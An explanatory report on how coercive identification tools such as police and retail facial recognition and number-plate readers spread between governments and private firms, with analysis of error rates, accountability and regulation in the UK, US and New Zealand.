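# Governing AI Capabilities That Pass from State Agencies to Private Actors

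## What it means for a state capability to reach private hands

Governments were early users of tools that match faces to names, score people for risk, mark them as suspects and break into their phones. Private actors, meaning anyone outside government, now use many of the same tools. They include companies, landlords, clubs, stalkers and criminal gangs. Each of these tools is a *coercive capability*, a technical means of identifying, excluding, penalising or intruding on people without their agreement. Governing such capabilities means deciding who may hold them, on what conditions, and what holders owe the people they use them on. Governments and developers now face similar decisions about the most capable AI models.

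Dalston, in east London, has both state and private versions of facial recognition. In December 2025, a police van on Kingsland High Street scanned passing faces and picked out a man wanted for child sex offences, whom officers then arrested, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Child sex offender identified through Met’s Live Facial Recognition sentenced*. Police returned to the street on 28 April 2026 and, in a little over six hours, compared about 22,700 faces with a *watchlist* of 17,913 people whose appearance would trigger an alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports 16 alerts, all correct, and eight arrests.

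A passer-by who then went to buy groceries at Sainsbury's in Dalston could have been scanned again. In *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), Sainsbury's announced in January that it was extending face recognition to that branch. Its list contains people whom participating stores have linked to violence, aggression or crime. Signs tell customers about the cameras, trained staff review each alert before acting, and the system immediately deletes the image of anyone it does not recognise. After an alert, a police officer can make an arrest, while a shop worker can ask the customer to leave. The Met publishes the number of alerts and errors for each deployment, but the Sainsbury's announcement gave only an accuracy figure of 99.98%.

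### Three techniques and two worries

*Identification* means matching a face, number plate or other trace to a known person or record. A border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, and a private car park reads a plate and looks up the payment. *Risk scoring* uses data about a person to estimate, as a number, how likely some outcome is. Tax offices score returns to choose which to audit, and lenders score applicants to estimate how likely they are to default. *Predictive flagging* marks a person as a likely wrongdoer before anyone has found wrongdoing in that case. Customs software may pick out a passenger for a search because her route resembles a smuggler's, and bank software may freeze a transfer because it resembles money laundering.

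Real systems mix these. The police cameras in Dalston identify people the force is already looking for, so an alert concerns an existing matter. The supermarket's cameras also identify people, but staff then flag them by treating an old report as a prediction about today's visit.

One common worry about all three is *function creep*, the use of a tool or dataset for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Function creep is easy to allege but can't be established unless the purpose was written down at the start. When the Met published its 2025 report on the cameras, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that police were not mainly finding serious wanted criminals. That would be function creep if the vans had been justified as a way to catch dangerous fugitives. But the Met's stated purposes are broader (crime hotspots, missing people, public events, critical infrastructure),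 and the force could fairly answer that it never promised to use the vans only to find fugitives.

The other worry is weak *accountability*, meaning duties to justify, disclose and correct a decision, with someone able to enforce them. A sign at a shop door provides some disclosure, but a customer whom staff have wrongly thrown out also needs a reason, a correction and somebody who can order the correction. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reported that workers at another London branch of Sainsbury's removed an innocent man in February 2026. When he asked why, they pointed him to a poster in the window and told him to contact the firm that supplies the system. The supplier replied that he was not in its database. UK data protection law applies to both shops and police, and the police have further public-law duties, but these legal duties do not ensure that a customer can get a mistake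 corrected on the spot.

### How a firm can coerce without a prison

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) is the classic argument against reserving the word "coercion" for bodies that, unlike a supermarket, can lock people up, as many people would. Robert Hale, an American law professor, was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who held that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that property law also forbids strangers to handle an owner's goods even peacefully. The owner can keep or lift that ban, and so can name a price for lifting it.

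A customer may have to pay only five cents for a bag of peanuts. A person with no money, land or machinery may have to spend a working life on an employer's terms, because property law also puts the food, the fields and the factories out of reach. Hale argued that in both cases people comply to escape something they like less, which exists because the state backs the owner's refusal. He wanted to use the word "coercion" "in a sense which involves no moral judgment", and he thought customers and workers coerce owners in turn by withholding cash and labour.

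A shop can enforce a ban on people on a watchlist because the law supports its right to keep people out. Lenders, landlords, employers and banks can likewise refuse credit, reject tenants, turn down applicants and close accounts. These exclusions matter more than losing access to a shop, and none requires the power to imprison anyone. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, write in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) that people may reasonably see exclusion from a shop or venue on the strength of a face match alone, "without recourse", as an unwelcome growth of state or private power.

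The obvious reply is that customers can go elsewhere. Libertarians make a general version of this argument. An essay on the Mises Institute's site criticises the economist Friedrich Hayek for stretching "coercion" to cover a nagging spouse, since the other partner is free to leave. On this view, a shopper who dislikes cameras or gets banned has lost nothing he had a right to.

Hale already concedes part of this in his peanut example. The seller cannot demand a price that would be worse for the buyer than going to another seller or going without, so the buyer's power to leave limits the owner's power. How much it does so depends on the circumstances, which watchlists change. The Independent reported that alerts at Sainsbury's can rest on incidents submitted by other nearby retailers using the same system. A ban that follows a customer to other shops leaves fewer alternatives than a ban from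 one shop. The scale of use also matters. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the chain had the system in 55 stores and planned to add up to 150 before Christmas. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reported that in August the chain paused facial recognition cameras after staff wrongly ejected another shopper, an error it attributed to people and not to the software.

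A harder objection is that Hale's argument proves too much. *Are Markets Coercive?*, by the philosopher who blogs as bleedingheartlibertarian, points out that the law also protects a person's right to keep both kidneys. If refusing access to property is coercion, then refusing to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it, which seems absurd. The post proposes keeping Hale's factual test of whether one party's legally backed power narrows another's options, and then asking how much the narrowing matters. That depends on how important the lost option is, what alternatives remain, and how directly the power affects the person.

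Hale's account of coercion seems best applied here by asking whether someone refused in one place can go to another. A ban from one of five corner shops is coercive only in a weak sense that should trouble few people. But when every lender refuses someone because they all consult the same score, that person can be shut out of a home, and telling them to go elsewhere is no answer.

### Counting errors

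The harm an exclusion system does also depends on how often it is wrong, and that depends on four quantities that people routinely confuse.

The *threshold* is the similarity or score above which a system raises an alert or refuses a person. The Met used a minimum threshold of 0.64 in its 2026 deployments. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people on the list. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people in which the system wrongly treats them as the same person. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. The *base rate* is the share of people passing the camera who are on the list.

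The counts below come from the Met, except those for the British Transport Police's station pilot, which come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Place, 2026 | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per 100,000 faces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalston, 28 April | 22,728 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
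| Wood Green, 18 March | 31,360 | 20 | 2 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Shoreditch, 21 August | 2,953 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| London stations pilot | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0% |

(The Wood Green figure for correct alerts includes one that police could not confirm.)

Compare Wood Green with the stations. Wood Green had about twenty times as many false alerts per face, and yet nine in ten of its alerts were right, while the only alert at the stations was wrong. The base rate explains how this can happen. If a fraction *b* of passers-by are on the list, the system catches a fraction *h* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else, then

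precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If listed people had been ten times rarer where the Wood Green cameras stood, and nothing else had been different, the cameras would have produced about two correct alerts and two false ones, a precision of 50%. If listed people had been a hundred times rarer than they actually were, precision would have been about 9%, even though the software would have been just as good.

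One alert is too little to judge the station system by, and the counts don't show whether no listed person passed or the cameras missed some. But the comparison also holds at a larger scale. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the Met had a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. That is the same per-face rate as in the station pilot. The Met's deployments led to 962 arrests over that year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), while the pilot produced no correct alerts.

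The false match rate is much smaller than any number in the table because it divides errors by comparisons. At Wood Green, the system compared each of 31,360 faces with 17,338 listed people and made two errors in about 544 million comparisons, or one in 270 million. The chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is roughly the false match rate times the length of the list. Shops that pool their lists should therefore expect false alerts to roughly double when the list doubles, even if the algorithm stays the same.

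Sainsbury's did not explain what its 99.98% figure measures. If it is the share of faces the system handles correctly, the system makes 20 errors per 100,000 faces, three times the Wood Green rate. If it is the share of alerts that are correct, only one alert in 5,000 is wrong, which would be excellent.

Average error rates also conceal differences between groups. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in that year involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force rightly called the sample very small, and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its direction is still consistent with the wider evidence. The National Academies found that many systems used in the United States, trained on disproportionately white datasets, produce false matches at consistently higher rates for Black, Asian American and Native American people.

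None of these measures captures what people do after the alert. If a guard receives a correct alert but walks up to the wrong customer, precision stays at 100%.

### Which way capabilities move

People usually describe coercive capabilities as passing from secret agencies to private actors. The best-known statement of this view is *Why It's Important to Publish the NSA Programs*, an October 2013 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had just exposed the hacking methods of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Schneier wrote that "today's NSA secret techniques are tomorrow's PhD theses" and, a day later, the tools of cybercriminals.

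Schneier expected others to find the same techniques independently, because other governments do similar research in secret and academics and hackers do it in the open. The NSA had also proved bad at keeping secrets, and he doubted that Snowden was the first contractor to walk out with some. When an agency secretly installs a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), anyone who discovers it can use it. He noted that criminals in Greece, Italy and elsewhere had already exploited backdoors that governments had required.

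These reasons describe different processes. After a leak or the theft of a backdoor, private users hold something the state made, and tighter security at the agency might have prevented it. With independent discovery, nothing has left the agency, so secrecy there would not help. The slogan also implies a short *diffusion lag*, the time between the first holder having a capability and a wider group having it, but doesn't estimate it. A commenter under the essay asked whether it matters if an *exploit*, code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a device, becomes public after more than a few years, when most people will have moved to a newer version. That depends on how quickly people update, which varies a great deal.

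Schneier's account is *state first*. Other capabilities have been *private first*, passing from firms to the state. Clearview AI, the largest private supplier of face searches to American police, built its database by collecting public photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. It had more than 30 billion images by the time the National Academies wrote, and in 2021 it counted 3,100 law enforcement agencies as customers. Rules aimed only at what agencies build for themselves would have missed this capability, because police bought it from a firm.

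In the third pattern, state and private use grow together and reinforce each other, as in London. According to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026), the supplier behind the supermarket cameras was due to start alerting police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a store. Police officers would then be acting on a private list, and civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation". In a case like this, it makes little sense to ask how long the capability took to pass from one side to the other, because both sides are building it at once.

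## The routes by which a capability leaves the state

Even when a capability starts with the state, as Schneier supposed, how it spreads depends on what gets out. A working tool, a set of records, a specialist's know-how and a legal duty all spread in different ways, and a control that stops one may not stop another. Five routes are common, and most cases involve more than one.

### Five ways out

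The most ordinary route is a sale. A firm builds a product for a government, often at public expense, and then offers it to anyone who can pay. The tool arrives in working order, so the buyer needs little skill. Private customers benefit, and the vendor can spread its development costs over more buyers. Price, contract terms and export licences all slow this route, but a government has to impose the last two before the firm finds its other buyers.

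Governments also push capabilities out on purpose. In *delegated screening*, the law requires or presses private firms to check people for the state. Airlines inspect passengers' visas because governments fine them for carrying people without one, and banks must look for suspicious payments. The state passes a duty to the firm, which has to hire staff and buy software to perform it. The state gets checks it doesn't pay for, and the firm can also use its new screening department for its own purposes. Legislatures take time and firms complain about the cost, but once a law has a start date, firms have to adopt the screening.

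An agency can share its data without sharing its tools. A firm with a wanted list or a vehicle register can use an ordinary camera to identify people at very little cost, because the state has already collected the data. Privacy law and official secrecy slow the sharing. Bad data does too, since a firm that acts on outdated records ends up penalising the wrong people. An agency that stops sending new records can seldom get back the copies it has already shared.

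People carry capabilities out as well. An analyst who leaves an intelligence agency for a security company takes her skill to her new employer, usually legally. Someone who steals the files takes the tool itself, which may then reach anyone, including criminals, who have already used stolen government hacking code. Vetting and secrecy laws slow both kinds of transfer. Skill is also slower to transfer because a specialist needs colleagues, equipment and data before she can repeat her agency work.

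A capability can leave the state without a sale or a leak when researchers publish a method and the parts get cheaper. Anyone with the engineering ability can use the published knowledge to reproduce the capability, including people the agency has never heard of. Cost limits this route at first, but the limit weakens each year without anyone deciding that it should.

### What sets the speed

The political scientist Michael Horowitz asked a similar question about armed forces, namely why some military innovations spread widely while others hardly spread at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposes adoption-capacity theory. He argues that once others know about an innovation, its spread depends mostly on its *financial intensity*, meaning the money needed to adopt it, and on the *organisational capital* it demands, roughly an organisation's ability to change how it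 works.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change. Since the Second World War, more countries have acquired the ships than have adopted carrier warfare, and most have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation. Their cost also falls as information spreads and more scientists gain experience, and a state can pay for a programme gradually, so more states can acquire them over time. Suicide bombing raises mainly organisational problems. Older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz attributes this to the older groups' settled habits and the layers of decision-makers who could veto a change.

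The last case makes the theory useful here because it covers non-state groups, but it is also the most disputed. Critics have objected that Horowitz used a group's age to measure its flexibility, when its size would be a better guide. More broadly, the theory becomes circular if the only evidence that an innovation was hard to absorb is that few organisations absorbed it. Anyone applying it needs evidence of prices and reorganisation that doesn't depend on who eventually adopted the innovation.

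Coercive capabilities also depend on data, whereas a navy can sail a carrier without anybody's records. A camera that reads number plates perfectly cannot help find a wanted car unless its owner has a list to compare the plates with or a store of earlier sightings. Data is therefore a third condition, alongside money and organisation.

### Number plates, from a police laboratory to the car park

Automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR in Britain, ALPR in the United States) turns a photograph of a plate into text that a computer can look up. The Police Scientific Development Branch, a research unit of Britain's Home Office, invented it in 1976. Geoffrey Hill, one of the engineers behind its early commercial development, dates the working prototypes to 1979, with trials at the Dartford Tunnel, east of London, to detect stolen vehicles (*Who invented ANPR?*, Traffic Technology Today, 2026).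 *Driving down crime* (Howell and Chowles, 2007) places the first arrest using ANPR in 1981.

The early dates don't quite fit together. *What's Wrong With ANPR?* (2013), a report by the campaign group No CCTV, reproduces documents from the period. One, the police inspectorate's report for 1980, says a contractor was still building a model of the prototype. Another, a 1984 report for the Greater London Council, says the Dartford trial ran from July to October 1982, after the supposed first arrest. The arrest may have come from an earlier installation, since the inspectorate mentioned plans for one with a police force.

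Accounts of the purpose also differ. According to *Automated License Plate Recognition*, a report from the University of the Fraser Valley in Canada, the branch wanted a way to combat IRA car bombs. To call the later uses function creep, one must first establish whether the original targets were car thieves or bombers.

By 1984 the Home Office had a scanner on a bridge over the M1 motorway. A minicomputer in a nearby hut compared each number plate with a list from the Police National Computer. Each check took 15 seconds, and the engineers wanted to get that below one second. The department stopped using the scanner in 1985, after two years of tests. Officials said that it worked but cost too much for widespread use, though they did not rule out trying again if electronics became cheaper. A crime prevention magazine put the cost of a working system at £60,000, compared with an earlier guess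 of £10,000 in the report for the Greater London Council.

The technology left the state through sale. EMI Electronics won the first industrial contract, and then a small firm, Computer Recognition Systems, became the main commercial developer. Its core business was using cameras to check the quality of goods on production lines, so part of the skill came from private industry rather than the Home Office. An engineering consultancy, Travers Morgan, saw a use for the technology in traffic surveys, which until then had relied on manual counts and roadside interviews. For a demonstration to the Department of Transport, the two firms set up about 50 cameras over the M25, M3 and M4 motorways, one for each lane. They recorded three hours of morning traffic and matched plates at the entry and exit points to find each matched vehicle's route and journey time. The software typically read between 70%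 and 90% of plates, and the surveyors scaled up their results to cover the rest.

With the M1 scanner, police could check whether a passing car was on their list. The surveyors needed no list, because they could reconstruct journeys by matching the cameras' own records. They wanted only the totals, but the same matching also shows where a particular car went.

Two cameras a known distance apart can also measure a car's average speed. In 1993 the same two firms tried this at roadworks on the M20 in Kent, where a sign displayed the plates of speeding drivers. The share of vehicles exceeding the 50 mph limit fell from 36.3% to 17% after two weeks. Police could not prosecute anyone, because the Home Office had not yet approved the equipment. Before approving it, the Home Office had to revise its speed meter handbook to cover digital technology and write a new handbook for video. The consortium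 promoting the system broke up during the wait, and another company launched the first approved version in 1999.

A private user that did not need to prosecute could move faster. In 1996 and 1997, BAA, the privatised company that ran Heathrow, wanted to keep ordinary traffic out of a new bus lane near the airport. Computer Recognition Systems helped supply cameras and a sign that showed offending drivers their own plate. The system deterred them even though it had no Home Office approval. Hill managed the project himself after leaving Travers Morgan to set up his own firm, so skill was moving with staff, but between private companies rather than out of the state.

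Private users can overtake the agency that invented a tool in large part because they often need less from it. A police force needed evidence that would support a penalty, and the Home Office had to change its own rules to allow that, while BAA only needed drivers to change lanes. The state faced most of the organisational barrier, in Horowitz's sense.

Falling costs then drove much of the technology's spread. By 2007, according to Howell and Chowles, the software ran on a standard Windows PC. The remaining work for the police was largely in organisation and data. A project called Laser paired the cameras with dedicated teams of officers who stopped the cars, first in nine forces, then 23, then all 43. An evaluation of its second phase credited the teams with bringing more than three times as many offences to justice as conventional policing. The police's national coordinator for the technology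 attributed this partly to better data to match the plates against.

The College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013), the official guidance for British investigators, lists garages, shopping centres and car parks among the technology's commercial users. To pursue a driver who hasn't paid, a car park operator needs a name and address, which it can request from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, the keeper of the national register, if it has reasonable cause. The operator can buy the camera cheaply, but it relies on state data to bill the driver. In the United States, repossession agents fit cameras to their own cars and compare the plates they pass with lenders' lists of borrowers in default. Both the cameras and the lists come from private firms.

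British police and private number-plate systems have stayed mostly separate. The College of Policing tells investigators that plate data collected by a company, such as a car park operator, may be held outside the national police service, and that they will have to identify and retrieve it much as they would CCTV footage.

### Flock Safety and the state as a customer

The American company Flock Safety removed much of that separation. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company's solar-powered cameras are in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states. Police departments and private residential communities run by homeowners' associations buy them. The cameras log a vehicle's plate, make, model, colour and other identifying details. Officers can search by description, such as a bumper sticker, across thousands of jurisdictions.

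The technology spread this far through sale and falling costs, and Flock also reduced the organisation needed to use it. A homeowners' association could never have run the Home Office's hut beside the M1, but it can sign a contract for a camera and a searchable record. The price has also fallen. Runnels (2026), in *Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras*, reports that the Texas Department of Public Safety was installing almost 1,200 cameras under a three-year contract worth $15.9 million. That is about $13,000 a camera if the money bought nothing else, compared with £60,000 for a 1980s system, before adjusting for inflation.

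Flock's customers also share data with one another. A single camera at an estate's gate records who comes and goes there. When many owners share their sightings, police can follow a car across a wider area than any one owner's cameras cover, and every new camera makes the shared record more useful.

Some of those owners are shops. Public records show that the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, could use plate readers at 173 Lowe's hardware stores around the country, and cameras and gunshot-detecting microphones at dozens of Home Depot stores in Texas (Koebler, 2025, *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras*). Flock told Koebler that private owners have more restrictive sharing options than government agencies, which can open their cameras to a statewide or nationwide network. A year later both chains were still using the cameras against theft and fraud (Rawlins-Wilson,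 2026, *Yes, Home Depot And Lowe's Have Flock Cameras In Their Parking Lots*). By September, 56 online creators were urging them to stop (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Influencers With 46M Followers Want Home Depot, Lowe's to Drop Flock*).

Plate-reading technology began in a state laboratory. British governments have bought plate readers from private firms since the 1990s, but for their own roads and under their own rules. American police departments now rent cameras from Flock and can also search its private network for sightings from cameras with other owners, including shops.

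Public money has helped the network grow. The Texas Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a state agency, has spent at least $30 million helping police install at least 3,200 Flock cameras since 2023, Runnels reports. The money came from a $1 charge on car insurance policies, which legislators created to combat the theft of catalytic converters. Legislators told the Texas Tribune that nobody had discussed plate readers before the law passed. This is a fairly clear case of purpose drift, though it involved money rather than a dataset.

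The network is clearly useful to the police. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, investigators had only a description of a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino reports that Providence police searched 30 days of records from more than 70 cameras. They found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December, read its plate and traced the suspect in less than a week.

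She also reports that police arrested a Florida officer in August 2026 over more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car. He allegedly used his official login for a private purpose. He had not resigned, and no tool had left the state. Rules on sales cannot address this variant of the staff route.

### Cancelled contracts, votes and state rules

Communities have ended 82 Flock contracts since 2021, by Gioino's count, a small number compared with the more than 5,000 communities that have cameras. In upstate New York, Auburn and Ithaca both ended their contracts after disputes over privacy, according to *New York lawmakers debate 48-hour limit on license plate camera records* (2026). The pressure rose sharply in the second half of 2026. *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026) covers two local votes in November. In League City, a suburb of Houston, 25,436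 people voted against keeping the police department's cameras and 21,673 voted to keep them, according to unofficial results. More than 400 agencies could search the city's records, while local police used the system about 200 times a month. The vote was advisory, but the council had already promised to follow it.

Missouri's governor chose to keep automated license plate readers but limit them, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). New York legislators addressed private plate readers separately, passing a bill under which consumer protection officials would regulate them, according to a summary of a Spectrum News report in Crow's Nest's *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026).

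| Place, 2026 | Decision | Whose cameras it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, August | Governor stops state agencies funding Flock cameras | Those that state money would buy |
| Missouri, September | Police must delete most data within 30 days; vendors may not sell or share it | State agencies and state-funded local police |
| New York, October | Legislature passes a bill on private plate readers | Private owners; police are exempt |
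| League City, Texas, November | Voters reject the cameras, 54% to 46% | 55 city cameras |
| York, Maine, November | Voters ban the cameras and require a vote on future surveillance technology | The town's |

Most of these measures apply to the state as a buyer, so a shop in League City can keep its plate readers after the city takes its own down. The Texas order may have a limited effect even on police, because most of the money cities get for the cameras comes from the federal government, according to the governor's spokesman. New York's October bill would do the reverse and leave police networks alone. Hughes (2026) reported in *NYS lawmakers look to regulate Flock automated license plate readers* that, as of early November, the state had no minimum standards for how anyone collected, kept or used plate-reader data.

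At least 28 states have laws that expressly address license plate readers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*. Such laws can also limit how long records are kept. Flock says it typically deletes data after 30 days, but the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found at least one contract that let the company keep it for five years. New York lawmakers have been debating a 48-hour limit.

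A limit that short would hinder some investigations. Had it applied in Providence, a search three days after the shooting would have found no sightings from that day. It would also protect people from anyone who later wanted to look back over months of their movements. It would do much less for the woman in Florida, whom the officer searched for more than once a day on average from September 2024 to June 2026. An officer who checks that often has little need of old records, so stopping him would have required someone to read the search logs.

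## Face recognition in shops, venues and personal devices

Number-plate recognition began in a state laboratory and later became a commercial product. Face recognition passed from the state less directly, because firms built most of the systems now in use. The American government paid for early research, collected photographs that developers could share, and ran tests that showed buyers which products worked.

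### Photographs and tests from the state

In September 1993 the US Department of Defense started the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET) to develop software to help security, intelligence and police staff recognise people. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the first year-long phase was meant to establish whether automatic face recognition was viable and to set a baseline for measuring progress.

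Developers at the time needed many photographs of many people and a common test, because a developer who used only private photographs could not show that one method beat another. FERET supplied both, and its database had grown to 14,126 images of 1,199 people by the time Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1999) described it.

P. Jonathon Phillips, who had been FERET's technical agent at an army laboratory, later tested commercial products at NIST. The USA Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, mandated one round of tests. Fourteen vendors signed up, and Phillips explained in Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) that each first had to prove in a dry run that its program could read the test images. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported tests on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, about ten thousand times as many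 people as FERET had.

NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In one-to-one matching, the software decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking. In one-to-many matching, it compares one face with everyone on a list. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) divides one-to-many matching into two types, depending on the threshold score a match must reach. With the threshold at zero, the software always returns its closest candidates, and an investigator decides whether any of them is right. With a threshold above zero, it returns only matches that reach it. Detectives searching for an unknown suspect usually use a zero threshold, while the police vans in Dalston and the cameras in a supermarket use a higher one.

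Police investigators have made serious mistakes with candidate lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

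Retailers now rely on US government tests too. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand cooperative with more than 300 stores, uses software from the Australian firm Vix Vizion. It defends that choice partly by citing NIST's finding that the software was highly accurate on images of people who were not posing. But NIST does not test a grocer's cameras, list of offenders or staff.

### From a face to an alert

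Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the steps in a working shop system, each of which can fail in a different way.

The software first has to find a face in the video, and a cap, a turned head or bad light can make it fail. A banned customer can then walk in without anyone knowing the system missed them. Shops can seldom count these misses, though they can count false alerts.

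Next the software turns the face into a *biometric template*, a list of numbers (a vector) that serves as a set of coordinates. Developers train the software on many photographs so that templates of the same person are close together and templates of different people are far apart. If the training photographs include few people from a group, the software may place members of that group too close together and confuse them with one another. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, worried about this for Māori and Pacific shoppers because the developer had not trained the software on New Zealand's population. The developer had trained it on similar groups in Australia, which reduced the risk, according to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future facial recognition technology in New Zealand*.

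The software compares each template with those on the store's watchlist. After an incident, staff add a person by hand, using a still from the store's security cameras. Two staff members must confirm that the person meets the criteria and that the picture is good enough. Offenders stay on the list for up to two years and accomplices for three months. A blurred still can match many innocent people, and even a clear one can do harm if the reason for listing the person is bad. In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. The software correctly identified one of them, a mother who had come to a show at Radio City Music Hall with her daughter's Girl Scout troop, and guards turned her away.

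Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score at or above the threshold triggers an alert. Foodstuffs first set its threshold at 90%, then raised it to 92.5%, and now uses 93%. A score of 90% does not appear to mean a 90% chance that the match is right, although the Commissioner's office described the threshold as a likelihood. If the scores were probabilities, staff should have confirmed at least 1,568 of the 1,742 alerts in Foodstuffs' 2024 trial, but they confirmed 1,208. Some of the other alerts may have been right without staff getting a good enough look to confirm them, but the gap of 360 is large.

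After an alert, two trained staff members must each compare the images. If both agree on the match, they decide how to respond; otherwise they are to do nothing. This check is of little use if staff assume the computer is right or skip it when the shop is busy. In Foodstuffs North Island's early published results, staff asked the person to leave after just under half of alerts, only watched the person after about a quarter, and took no action after another quarter.

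The system deletes unmatched images within 60 seconds and matched ones at midnight. Foodstuffs keeps a written record of each alert for three years, without the image.

### How many false alerts to expect

As with the police cameras, the chance that an innocent person sets off an alert is roughly the false match rate, *f*, times the number of people on the watchlist, *N*. Over *S* scans, that gives

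expected false alerts ≈ *S* × *N* × *f*.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), cameras in New Zealand's trial made 225,972,004 scans in 25 stores between 8 February and 7 September 2024. The system raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, a precision of about 69%. The other 534 alerts come to about 2.4 per million scans, close to the Metropolitan Police's three false alerts per million faces.

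At this rate, a chain that made 10 million scans a day would get about 24 unconfirmed alerts. The trial stores each averaged about 42,000 scans a day, so 10 million scans would take roughly 235 stores, each getting one unconfirmed alert about every ten days. Staff could reasonably be expected to check each one carefully.

But the result depends heavily on *N*. Foodstuffs keeps a separate watchlist for each store. If those 235 stores pooled their lists and kept the same threshold, and no name appeared on more than one list, each shopper would be compared against a list 235 times as long. The chain would get about 5,600 unconfirmed alerts a day instead of 24. The section on watchlists covers firms that do share lists.

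The formula also explains why software that is good enough for a phone can be too inaccurate for a shop. NIST's one-to-one tests use a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that rate, a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a phone, which compares each face only with its owner's. With a hypothetical watchlist of 100 people, the same rate would have produced about 22,600 false alerts in the New Zealand trial. Shops therefore have to set much stricter thresholds, which cause the software to miss more people on the watchlist.

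The simple formula is too optimistic for some shoppers. The count of 226 million includes repeated scans of the same people, and 42,000 scans a day is surely far more than the number of customers in one supermarket. If the cameras scanned each visitor ten times, the rate was about 24 unconfirmed alerts per million visits. The false match rate also varies between people, so a shopper who looks like someone on the list may set off an alert every week, while most people never will.

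### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs North Island had used face recognition since at least 2018, well before it ran a formal trial. *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* (O'Shea, 2024) reports that the consumer group Consumer NZ found the technology in 29 stores in 2022. The deputy privacy commissioner then said that the company appeared to have kept no record of whether the cameras made anyone safer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner says that the Commissioner recommended a trial, monitored it and ran an inquiry alongside it.

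Foodstuffs hired an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to design and evaluate the trial. The plan was to compare the 25 stores with others that did not use the cameras. Sagen reports in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, that the comparison stores lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators came to rely on changes in outcomes over time. The stores had not been randomly assigned to the two groups.

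Scarlatti estimated that face recognition reduced serious harm (assaults, abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct) by 16%. The reduction was about 100 incidents, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. Scarlatti's director attributed around half of it to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away.

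O'Shea did not believe an earlier estimate of 130 incidents avoided. Foodstuffs had reported 130 incidents of assault or abuse in all 320 of its stores over six months, so 25 stores could hardly have prevented that many. The final estimate of 100 incidents avoided, or 16% of the total, implies that the trial stores would have had about 625 incidents without the cameras, or 25 each, which is far above the figure O'Shea used. Foodstuffs also keeps a broader count, which includes burglaries and breaches of trespass notices. That count was 7,257 in 2025, or about 14 per store over seven months. The trial stores may have had about twice as many incidents as the average store, or their staff may have recorded more of what happened. Foodstuffs could have settled this by publishing how many incidents it had expected in those stores, but it refused Consumer NZ's request for the figure.

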